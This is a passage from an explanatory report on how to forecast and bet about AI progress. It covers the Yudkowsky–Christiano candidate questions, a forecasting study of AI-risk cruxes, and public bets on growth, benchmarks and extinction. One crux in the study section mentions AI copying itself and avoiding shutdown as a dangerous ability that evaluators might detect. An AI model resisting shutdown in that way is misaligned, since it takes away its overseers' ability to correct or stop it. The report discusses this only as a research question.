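| $50 billion goes into one AI project | Raised $100 billion on one model as a possibility | Weak evidence for Christiano | Depends on what counts as a project |
| $10 trillion goes into training one model | Not until after the main danger has passed | About 20 to 1 in favor of Christiano | Far off |
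| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Expects it | Almost rules it out | Has not happened |
| Several benchmark trends break upward together | Willing to bet, no number | Reluctant to settle terms, no number | Progress sped up in 2024 on some measures |

The Riemann Hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. Yudkowsky suggested it because a proof would be a great intellectual feat with little economic value, and he thinks AI could achieve such feats well before it has much effect on growth. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would give the event a probability above 90%. In that case, the question would have provided at least one bit of evidence on average, far more than the IMO bet.

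Yudkowsky's actual numbers were much lower. He was confident that fast growth would not come first, but not that anyone would get around to proving this theorem before the world ended. He gave 65% if there was a long time left and 40% if there were only about five years. Against Christiano's 33%, those figures are worth 0.30 bit and 0.01 bit. In Yudkowsky's view, most of the ways the question could resolve "no" would also leave nobody alive to score it.

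The candidate also does badly at the fourth step. Christiano said he didn't know where formal mathematics belonged among the useful things AI could do, and that a proof would not surprise him much, so his 33% was mostly a guess about mathematics. The question remains open, though a proof looks less remote than it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the papers include a result about where the function in the hypothesis has no zeros, which is much weaker than the hypothesis itself. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast said they would not be that surprised if AI solved the problem within five years, a statement as hard to score as Yudkowsky's remark about translation.

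The question about innovations was much closer to the real dispute. Christiano thought that as a field grows, small groups become less likely to find an idea that changes everything. He therefore expected that within a few years no clever idea would help more than quadrupling spending on computing power. For transformative tasks, he expected the largest gains to be less than a factor of two. Yudkowsky expected at least one more big insight before AGI, and perhaps two to four.

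Checking the claim requires finding out how much computing power the old method needs to match the new one. Christiano tried this on the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The results seemed to show a gain of about 100 times for translation from English to German and about 10 times for English to French. This surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view. He said a tenfold gain in translation by DeepMind over Google Brain in the following year would also count significantly against him.

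Yudkowsky then tested the wording on an imaginary case, a good habit for anyone writing a question. In this case, DeepMind releases an excellent translation system in 2023, with a graph showing that it matches the previous best with a twelfth of the computing power. But the comparison is with a year-old system, and the new one includes a second, unrelated improvement. They couldn't easily say whether this would count. Yudkowsky also doubted that companies would release such data for their most expensive systems, and he was largely right.

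The most likely example since then is training language models to reason at length before they answer, which spread from late 2024. On hard mathematics problems, it seems to have helped as much as far more than a fourfold increase in computing power. But Christiano's definition of an innovation required the work behind it to be small compared with all previous work on the problem, and several of the largest AI companies had put a great deal of work into this one, so he could reasonably refuse to concede. With an agreed list of tasks and a named judge, this question would probably have been the best of the six.

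Yudkowsky worded the $50 billion candidate in two ways, once as money "invested in a model" and once as spending on particular AGI "megaprojects". Nothing publicly known has come close to the threshold under the first wording, but spending may already be well past it under the second. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Much of it is for AI data centers, but a data center trains many models and also runs them for customers, so somebody would have to decide how much of its cost belongs to one project.

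When people guess each other's forecasts, they can see a disagreement that isn't there, as happened with the $10 trillion version. Yudkowsky thought a training run costing that much would favor Christiano's view by perhaps 20 to 1. Christiano had mentioned $10 trillion as a rough total for all the work of building transformative AI, including chip factories and data centers. He did not expect anyone to spend that much on training a single model before people had faced the main danger from AI. Both would have given the event a very low probability for any year that mattered, so writing down their probabilities would have eliminated the 20 to 1 ratio.

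Total spending would have been a better subject for a bet. Christiano said that if AI as a whole grew slowly, he would take it as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he expected it to reach absurd levels quite fast. Yudkowsky said that very high spending would make him at least a little more inclined towards Christiano's view. Each had named a result that would count against him, so they could have chosen a spending threshold for 2026 and each given a probability of reaching it. If Christiano had said 70% and Yudkowsky 40%, the result would have provided about 0.27 bit of evidence on average, roughly six times as much as the IMO bet. Since spending has grown so much, Christiano would probably have won. He can't claim credit for this because they never agreed on a threshold and Yudkowsky never gave a number.

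The disagreement about world output is the clearest, but also the slowest to settle. Output has to grow about 19% a year to double in four years. In the comments, Christiano proposed a milder version, in which automation clearly causes growth above 10% for four years in a row before 2045, and gave it a 25% chance. If Yudkowsky had given this 1%, a yes would have favored Christiano by 4.6 bits, and a no would have favored Yudkowsky by 0.4 bit. But Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end. World output is still growing at an ordinary pace, which in 2026 favors neither of them.

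Cotra proposed picking a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. This suited Yudkowsky, who expected surprises but couldn't say where. Something like an upward break has since occurred. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

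However, those are trends over time, and Cotra's basket was about performance for a given size of model. Progress can speed up because companies spend more, without any break in how performance improves with model size. Christiano would count only a break in that relationship as significant evidence against him. Yudkowsky might well have won a bet on these measures if it had been about trends over time, but a bet on performance for a given model size might never have settled, because companies now rarely publish the sizes of their best models.

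### Tests that a view could fail

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory gains support when it passes a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. His example was a theory of climate that predicts rain at some point in April. Nobody should be impressed when that prediction comes true, because it nearly always rains in April. But if the theory correctly predicts which days it will rain, people should take it seriously.

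The likelihood ratio expresses the same idea. If one view gives an event a 90% chance and its rival gives it 85%, the event happening provides only 0.08 bits of evidence for the first view. If the first view gives the event 30% and its rival gives it 3%, the event happening provides 3.3 bits, even though the first view's holder thought it unlikely. People who list the events they feel most sure about therefore tend to produce a weak test, because their rivals are often sure of them too.

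Meehl's standard also helps with Christiano's complaint that all his forecasts were boring, because enough boring forecasts can together favor him if his opponent expects some of them to fail. Suppose Christiano gives each of ten possible surprises a 5% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 20%. Each surprise that doesn't happen favors Christiano by only 0.25 bits. But if the ten are independent, Christiano gives a 60% chance that none of them will happen, while Yudkowsky gives 11%, so a complete absence of surprises would favor Christiano by 5.6 to 1.

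This works only if Yudkowsky gave the 20% himself. If Christiano invents the figure for him, the result doesn't test Yudkowsky's forecasting. Yudkowsky avoided committing himself on most such questions, so Christiano could at best have compared his own forecasts with those of a third person who found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing.

### A trial with 22 forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more organized search. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read,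 argued and made forecasts. The median time spent was 80 hours among the skeptics and 31 hours among the concerned.

The skeptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may have caused little of even this small change, since many participants gave other reasons for changing their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. But a reader noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Rosenberg later presented the study in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

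The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. The researchers ranked these partly by value of information, which measures how much a person expects a crux to tell them about the main question. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 40% chance, and would raise the chance of catastrophe to 32% if the crux happened and lower it to 12% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove about 6% of their uncertainty about catastrophe, measured in bits. For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

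A question that is valuable to each of two people may not reduce their disagreement, but some questions would. Suppose a concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and would move to 30% if the answer to a question were yes and 10% if it were no. A skeptic puts the chance at 1%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The concerned person thinks a yes is 50% likely, and the skeptic thinks it is 10% likely. If the concerned person is right about how likely a yes is, the skeptic will rise to 3% on average, and the gap between them will shrink by 2 percentage points. If the skeptic is right, the concerned person will fall to 12% on average, and the gap will shrink by 8 points.

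In each case, the expected change is the difference between their forecasts for the crux multiplied by how strongly the mistaken person reacts to the answer:

(50% − 10%) × (5.5% − 0.5%) = 2 points, and (50% − 10%) × (30% − 10%) = 8 points.

If the two people agreed about the crux, the first factor would be zero, and neither could expect the answer to bring them closer. The second factor would be zero if the mistaken person didn't connect the crux with catastrophe. The third and fourth steps of the procedure check for these two problems. Rosenberg and colleagues were exploring a measure of this kind, which they call "counterpart credences", but had not yet included it in their results.

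One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the measure they did use, this question would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. Theoretical arguments seldom moved the skeptics, but they said a real demonstration would. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such abilities.

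The 5% figure depends heavily on measuring the gap in percentage points. Suppose a demonstration raised the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%. Most people would call that a major change of mind, but it closes only about 5% of the gap to 20%. Measured in log odds, it closes 43%. Percentage points are better for deciding how much harm to expect, but they show little of what a skeptic with a very low forecast could learn.

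The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Many common topics of public debate, including AI's near-term effect on the economy and its progress in many individual skills, were weak cruxes. One strong crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This may help predict opinions, but it is a poor test of a view because peers can be wrong too.

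Most of the disagreement seems to be about a later period. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). But the skeptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The groups also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, to some severely bad outcome from AI within a thousand years. People who expect much the same from the next few years can't learn much about each other from what happens in those years, however carefully they choose the questions.

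Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people disagree widely, there may be no single question whose answer would greatly reduce the disagreement, because if there were, they would already disagree less. Their argument seems too strong. People can't expect new evidence to move their own forecast in a particular direction, but they can reasonably expect it to move the forecast of someone they believe is wrong. In the study, 22 people failed to find a better question in eight weeks in 2023, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to try.

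### Asking experts what would change their minds

The institute also tried to get better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters one at a time. It asked them which events would significantly change their estimate of the risk from AI. It used the answers to build conditional trees, in which each event divides the future into branches and each branch has its own probabilities. For example, an expert might name a dangerous ability that AI could show by 2030. The interviewer then asks what the expert would most want to know next if that happened. In the branch where it hasn't happened, the expert may want to know something different.

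The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters estimated how much they would learn from the answers about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the tree questions that would settle in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting sites.

The sample was only eight people, and a ninefold increase in a very small number may still leave it small. The result also concerns how much each forecaster would learn, and learning does not necessarily bring two people closer together, as the example above shows. To adapt the method for a dispute, an interviewer could take both people through the same tree and look for the branches where their probabilities first differ. In 2021 this might have shown quickly that Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed about the next few benchmark scores and first differed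 on what would happen once AI could do most AI research.

### How much a set of related questions is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how their cruxes were correlated, and they list this as an open problem. For example, an AI system that seeks power in METR's tests is more likely to exist if AI can also write and deploy other AI systems. Someone who learned both facts would count some of the same evidence twice.

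To see how much difference this makes, suppose two people share *n* questions, and on each question the winner gains some amount of credit. If the questions are independent and the credit on each has variance *s*², the variance of the average is *s*²/*n*. If every pair of results has correlation *r*, the variance rises to

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the variance we would get from a smaller number of independent questions, namely

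*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about 3, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred would be equivalent to 3.3 independent questions, and no number of them would reach 3.4. AI questions can easily be this correlated, because one new model can raise dozens of benchmark scores in a day. The two measures of faster progress since 2024 are also correlated, because both come largely from testing the same companies' models.

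Dependence between questions weakens the argument from ten dull forecasts. If a single breakthrough would cause most of the ten surprises, Yudkowsky could give each of them 20% and still think there was a 50% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would then favor Christiano by little more than 1 to 1. To allow for this, both forecasters can give probabilities for combinations of results, or say how the answer to the first question would change their probability for the second. They can then calculate the ratio for the whole set from those combined probabilities, because multiplying the separate ratios is correct only for independent questions.

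Sometimes two people disagree about the correlation itself. Suppose both give each of the six benchmarks in Cotra's basket a 20% chance of breaking upward. One thinks each break would have its own cause, and so gives less than a 2% chance that four or more will break. The other expects one big insight to make all six break together or not at all, and so gives nearly a 20% chance. A bet on any single benchmark wouldn't distinguish their views, but if four or more broke, the result would favor the second person by more than 10 to 1. Yudkowsky's belief in a few large insights seems to imply something like the second view, and a forecast of the number of breaks would have tested it without requiring him to say which benchmark would break first.

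For most disputes, though, people should look for questions that have little to do with each other. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have combined a spending threshold, blind comparisons of AI systems, a published measurement of one innovation's effect, and the price of something that AI was supposed to make cheaper. They could have spread these questions over several years. Ten such questions with an average correlation of 0.05 would provide about as much evidence as seven independent questions. Fifty benchmark scores with an average correlation of 0.3 would provide about as much as three.

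## Deciding whether to bet, and setting the terms

Two people who disagree on a question can score each other's forecasts without betting, as long as both publish a probability. A bet adds a stake and a promise to pay, which can make people more careful about what they claim. But bets take time to arrange, and there are good reasons to turn one down.

### Reasons to bet

The economist Bryan Caplan has made public bets for nearly two decades and thinks people who make claims about the future should back them with money. Metaculus, which runs a series of questions on his bets, quotes his "Bettor's Oath", which includes the promise "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." A challenge can therefore be useful even if no bet follows. Someone who keeps saying that AI will soon transform the economy may realize, when offered odds, that they meant a 15% chance within ten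 years, and clarify the claim for their listeners.

Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a tax on bullshit. Suppose a pundit privately gives an event a 20% chance but says 60% to attract attention. If the pundit has to bet at the public number, staking $60 against someone else's $40, he or she expects to lose an average of $40 per bet. Someone who correctly believes the probability is 60% breaks even on average at those odds.

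Tabarrok recalled the phrase in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), about a bet in which he thought neither side was talking nonsense. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Tabarrok said he would side with Moll. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the agreed terms and links to the posts in which the parties negotiated them over about two days. People who know what they disagree about can evidently settle on terms much faster than Yudkowsky and Christiano did.

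### Reasons to decline

The other side's eagerness to bet is evidence about the outcome. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that a company will release a new AI model this year, and a stranger offers her an even-money bet that it won't. One in five strangers works for the company, knows the answer, and would always offer this bet if the answer is no and never if it is yes. The others don't know the answer and offer the bet half the time. Ann would then receive the offer 60% of the time if the answer is no, but only 40% of the time if it is yes. Taking this into account lowers her probability of a release to 50%, so her expected gain from the bet is zero.

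In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem. It applies to people who start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. If they are all rational, and all know this about each other, they will never make a purely speculative bet, because each would treat the others' willingness to bet as a warning. The theorem doesn't rule out bets between people like Yudkowsky and Christiano, who start from very different beliefs, but it is a reason to ask what the other person might know before accepting a bet.

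Vladimir Slepnev drew a practical rule from similar reasoning in his 2017 LessWrong post "Bet or update". If somebody offers you a bet that looks profitable at your stated probability, you should either take it or change the probability. By this rule, you may decline because the other side seems better informed, but you should then stop repeating the old probability.

A more ordinary reason to decline a bet is the time it takes. The expected profit is the combined stakes times the gap between the bettor's probability and the one implied by the odds. If Ann thinks an event is 60% likely and bets $100 on it at even odds, she expects to gain $200 × 10%, or $20. If she spends ten hours checking the facts and agreeing on the wording, she can expect to earn $2 an hour. If she skips the research, she may lose because she misunderstood the question.

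Betting can also hurt a person's reputation, even if they bet well. Christiano wrote in 2022 that people are more willing to throw a lost bet in someone's face than to give credit for a won one. The forecaster Matthew Barnett had a similar worry that year, after he and Tamay Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet against people who expected AGI soon. He wrote in the comments that his credibility might "blow up" if he lost, although he had never been very confident of winning. A reader told him not to worry, because making the bet was virtuous and few people had been willing to take it.

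Employees of AI companies have further reasons for caution. In the United States, Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, including on the prediction markets that the commission regulates. An employee who trades on an unannounced release date could therefore break the law, though the rule does not ban betting on AI in general. Employers can set stricter rules, so staff should read them before betting even a token amount. Winning a bet also shows little forecasting skill if the employee already knew the answer.

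### Publishing a shared list instead

When two people disagree modestly, answering a long list of questions is usually a better use of their time than betting. If one says 50% and the other 60%, a bet gives only about 0.03 bits of evidence on average, while fifty independent questions with the same gap give about 1.5 bits. At ten minutes a question, each person could answer all fifty in a little over eight hours, about as long as some people spend negotiating one bet.

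A shared list of questions also reduces the problem of the well-informed opponent. A person who proposes a bet can choose the subject they know best, but with a shared list both people answer every question, and each can write half of them. Neither person has to worry about unpaid debts or gambling laws.

With no money at stake, people may answer carelessly or never finish the list, so they could bet on their scores. For example, the person with the worse average Brier score could pay the other $10,000 times the difference. If one person's probabilities are exactly right and the other's are wrong by ten points on every question, the expected payment is $100. Neither can expect to gain by exaggerating, because each person controls only their own score and gets the best expected score by giving their real probabilities. But with fifty independent questions near 50%, luck would typically move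 the payment about $140 away from that average, so the worse forecaster would win fairly often.

A single bet makes more sense when the disagreement is large, or when one event would be so important that both people want to commit publicly beforehand.

### Odds and stakes

Any odds between the two people's probabilities let both expect to gain, but some divide the gain very unevenly. Suppose one person gives an event 40% and the other gives it 10%. If they bet at 25%, each expects to gain 15% of the combined stakes. At 12%, the second person expects to gain only 2% and has little reason to bet.

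The table shows the odds in five bets about AI, two of which this report has not yet described. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan bets that world output will neither quadruple nor halve from its 2024 level by 2044. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus bet on a collapse by the end of 2026. The last column shows how likely the event has to be for the person betting on it to expect a profit, if both sides keep their money until the bet ends.

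| Event | Stake on the event | Stake against it | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output per person jumps 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
| World output quadruples or halves by 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |
| The AI market crashes by the end of 2026 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% |
| AI reaches at least two of seven milestones by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
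| AI reaches at least two of the same seven by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |

Accepting a bet reveals only which side of the break-even probability a person is on. MacAskill would take the same side at 4 to 1 whether he thought a growth explosion had a 25% chance or a 90% chance. If the bettors want readers to score them afterwards, they should publish their probabilities next to the terms.

The 2030 bet in the last row caused an argument because its odds didn't match the claim it was meant to challenge. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a post that put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. A commenter pointed out that someone could believe this and still refuse a bet that required a probability above 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so people who expected AGI soon should find them much more likely than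 AGI itself. That is a fair reply, but it means that a refusal was weak evidence of what anyone thought of the original claim. Offering the bet didn't show much confidence either, since Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 version and took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning.

The right stake depends on who is betting, since $1,000 is trivial to one person and several months' savings to another. It should be large enough that both read the terms carefully, but small enough that the loser can easily pay. The parties to the growth bet arranged it as three separate bets between pairs of people, so that each could choose a comfortable amount and nobody has to cover another person's debt. Moll risks $40,000 to win $10,000, while Ho risks $200,000 to win $50,000.

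### Wording and judges

The growth bet shows how much wording even a simple economic question needs. It uses a named government series for real output per person, and compares each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier. This excludes a rebound from a recession, as Yudkowsky also wanted in 2021. For example, if output per person fell 10% from its peak and then grew 15% in a year, it would be only 3.5% above the old peak, and the bet would continue. Under another clause, only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

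The terms also deal with revised data, since first estimates of output often change. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't affect the bet. The bettors agreed that a neutral arbiter would settle disputes, but they put off choosing one. That choice will be much harder once both sides know which arbiter would favor them.

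A government can also stop publishing the statistics that a bet depends on. In the discussion of *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*, a bet on US unemployment, one person suggested that they appoint an arbiter or cancel the bet if the government stopped publishing the figures for political reasons. The other agreed to do so if the data became much less reliable or the definition changed.

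Caplan and Karnofsky chose to settle their bet by judgment instead of official figures. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that world output reached either limit in at least one year. Caplan has promised to count unusual production that statisticians might leave out, such as goods that autonomous AI systems make for their own purposes in outer space. These terms fit what Karnofsky expects, that the world will change drastically in one direction or the other. But they make Caplan the judge of his own bet, so they suit only people who trust each other. Caplan has named three backup judges in case either man dies or becomes incapacitated.

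Barnett and Besiroglu had a weaker arrangement for settling disputes about one of their milestones, a robot that can load and unload a dishwasher. They would ask the first author of the relevant paper or video whether the system met their conditions. Authors like to say their systems work, so this would have favored the people betting on AI. A knowledgeable person with no connection to the robot would have been a better judge.

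A precise criterion can also measure the wrong thing. Remmelt and Marcus define a crash as at least two of three results: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. To meet the first condition, OpenAI's revenue would have to fall by more than 90% from its level at the end of 2025. Share prices could halve, which most people would call a crash, without meeting the bet's definition. The bettors acknowledge that a crash is hard to define.

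### Paying, conceding and waiting

If bettors hand their stakes to a third party for years, the lost interest can make the bet unprofitable for both. Suppose two people each put $1,000 into an account that pays nothing for eight years, when they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. Each gives up $1,477 for a chance at $2,000, so each must be at least 74% confident of winning. If one thinks the event is 70% likely and the other 30%, each is only 70% confident of winning, so neither should make this bet despite their large disagreement. They can avoid the problem by using an account that earns interest.

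The growth bettors keep their money until the bet settles, adjust the payments for inflation, and rely on honor and reputation to make the loser pay. The loser may still default, so the odds should reflect that risk. At even odds, a bettor who sees a 10% chance that the other won't pay needs to be about 53% confident of winning to break even, instead of 50%. Courts in many US states won't enforce a private wager, so a written agreement may mainly serve to show the public who broke it.

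Besiroglu had suggested another way to handle a long wait, which he and Barnett offered to use. The two sides make a series of two-year contracts leading up to the final date. Money can then change hands before the eight years are up, and each contract gives both sides a reason to keep following the question.

Terms should also say when the loser has to concede. The growth bet settles as soon as a government release shows the condition has been met. Caplan and Karnofsky allow three months for payment and a public concession once the result is clear. If one of them dies first, nobody pays, but the bet still has an official winner.

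Someone who is losing a bet can also concede before the terms require it. If they have a 5% chance left of winning an even bet of $500, conceding costs them $50 on average compared with waiting. But other people learn sooner that the forecast has failed, and the loser gets some credit for saying so. The winner shouldn't announce the result alone, however confident they are, because their opponent may read the terms differently.

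### Betting on the end of the world

A person who bets on human extinction can't collect if it happens, so Caplan pays the pessimist first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he gave Greg Colbourn $250, which Colbourn can spend before the bet is settled. Colbourn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030.

Let *p* be Colbourn's probability that the world ends by the deadline, *t* the number of years until then, and *r* the rate at which he discounts later money for reasons other than the end of the world. At a rate of 5%, for example, he values $1.05 next year the same as $1 now. He comes out ahead, by his own beliefs, if

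250 > (1 − *p*) × 500/(1 + *r*)^*t*, or *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^*t*/2.

With no discounting, he needs a probability above 50%. At 5% a year over roughly three and three-quarter years, he needs about 40%.

In January 2017 Yudkowsky agreed to the same doubling, also with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Over thirteen years at 5%, he needed a probability of only about 6% to break even. (Caplan now describes the term as twelve years, which would make it about 10%.) The threshold is lower than in the shorter bet because a loan that doubles in thirteen years carries a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, while one that doubles in less than four carries a rate of about 20%.

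Each bet is therefore better evidence about one bettor's beliefs than about the other's. At the same 5% rate, and ignoring default, Caplan expects to profit if he puts the chance of extinction below the pessimist's break-even probability. His 2017 bet suggests that he put it below about 6%. He could have expected to profit from his 2026 bet even if he had put it at 30%, so that bet is weak evidence of how firmly he rejects the danger. Yudkowsky's acceptance of the 2017 terms is similarly weak evidence of his views, since even a mildly worried person could have taken them. Colbourn's acceptance of the 2026 terms seems to be much stronger evidence, because few people give extinction by 2030 a 40% chance.

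Even that conclusion is doubtful, because Colbourn might have been able to borrow at a lower rate elsewhere. A bank loan of $250 at 5% above inflation would cost him about $300 in 2030, not $500, and he wouldn't have to repay that loan if the world ended either. An ordinary loan at less than about 20% above inflation is better than Caplan's offer, whatever the probability of extinction. A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's post raised the same objection to such bets. Colbourn presumably accepted mainly to show that he meant what he said. Nathan Helm-Burger, who took Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet, gave that reason when someone suggested he ask for his money in advance.

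Caplan thinks people who took their fear of extinction from AI seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because someone who sees a 40% chance of extinction also sees a 60% chance of having to repay everything, possibly with ruined finances. They may also prefer to spend their time trying to prevent the disaster.

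Caplan also has to consider the risk of default. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that Colbourn won't repay if the world survives, the bet is worth taking only if he puts the probability of extinction below 25%, instead of 40%. The result can still be informative if both publish their probabilities. If Colbourn gives extinction 50% and Caplan gives it 1%, survival to 2030 will favor Caplan by almost one bit.

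### Four bets and what people learned

Three of the seven milestones that Barnett and Besiroglu chose in April 2022 were benchmark scores: more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems; and a score on a programming benchmark. The other four were an Olympiad gold medal under Christiano's rules, a very large training run, the dishwasher robot, and reliable self-driving by Tesla. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if any two happened. They bet $500 against $500 from a reader called Tomás B. on the 2026 deadline, and $500 against Helm-Burger's $1,500 on the 2030 deadline.

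The "any two" condition was riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than it looks. If the seven milestones were independent and each had only a 25% chance of being met, they would still have about a 56% chance of losing the bet.

Within months, a Google model did far better on MATH than earlier systems had. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He also learned that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so it was weak evidence of what newer models could do. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even point for each. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. The concessions were sound, since by the end of 2025 AI systems had scored above 90% on MATH problems and won Olympiad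 gold.

In a review of his reasoning, Barnett admitted he had missed that the programming benchmark accepted some incorrect programs, and that the trend in computing power already pointed towards the training-run milestone. He still thought the dishwasher was a good choice, but not the other milestones. Much of what he learned was therefore about the benchmarks. One reader thought he should now accept the view he had bet against, that AI could become extremely dangerous by 2025 to 2029. Barnett disagreed. His median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically transforms human life only from about 2070 to 2047. He could defend this distinction because he had said when he made the bet that he saw a huge gap between high benchmark scores and large economic effects.

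In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader that AI image generators would soon be able to combine the parts of a complicated scene correctly. The terms listed five descriptions, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder, and a system would make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for three of the five descriptions.

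Alexander announced after only three months that he had won his bet about AI-generated pictures, using images from Google's Imagen. The system wouldn't draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected that some details were wrong, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 he claimed victory again, with much better evidence from a newer OpenAI system. He had been right about what AI would learn to do, but his first announcement showed how easily a bettor can see success in an ambiguous picture. The terms should have named an outside judge and specified whether the descriptions could change.

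Caplan lost a bet on AI that he had expected to win comfortably. In January 2023, ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics midterms. He then bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. In March, GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A. Caplan had assumed from one poor result that improvement would be slow, but the next model was only weeks from release. He wrote and graded the exam himself, so he could have protected his bet by marking harshly, but didn't. This gives some support to Karnofsky's decision to let him judge their bet.

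The fourth case never became a bet. In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered Alexander a wager that the economy would stay basically normal for three years. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted the stake as $5,000 and the settlement date as 14 February 2029. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years*, deBoer complained that commentators kept accepting wild predictions about AI without evidence, and said he would believe in large effects when someone could show them to him.

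deBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, for example, and output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Many readers thought these limits absurdly generous to him. In a comment on Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer explained that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find limits that an ordinary disaster wouldn't break.

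Yet deBoer made the bet harder for himself by requiring every condition to hold. If the 17 conditions were independent and each had a 96% chance of holding, he would have only a 50% chance of winning. One condition was also ambiguous. It said that no "occupational category" in the official employment statistics could lose half its jobs, but didn't specify whether this meant broad groups or narrow occupations such as interpreters and translators. If it meant narrow ones, deBoer could lose because of one small profession, even if the rest of the economy was unchanged. In *zeshen's shortform*, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition quoted there except this one.

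Traders also saw this as the weak point. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, which priced the conditions separately, they put the jobs condition at 71% and the limit on productivity growth at 78%. The market on the whole bet stood at 60%, and the economist Arnold Kling also gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. If the conditions were independent, the five lowest prices alone would multiply to about 34%, so traders evidently expected the conditions to fail together, as they would if AI upended the economy.

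The only account of Alexander's response comes from deBoer. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander wanted ten years instead of three and that they never agreed. deBoer took the request for more time as a typical retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

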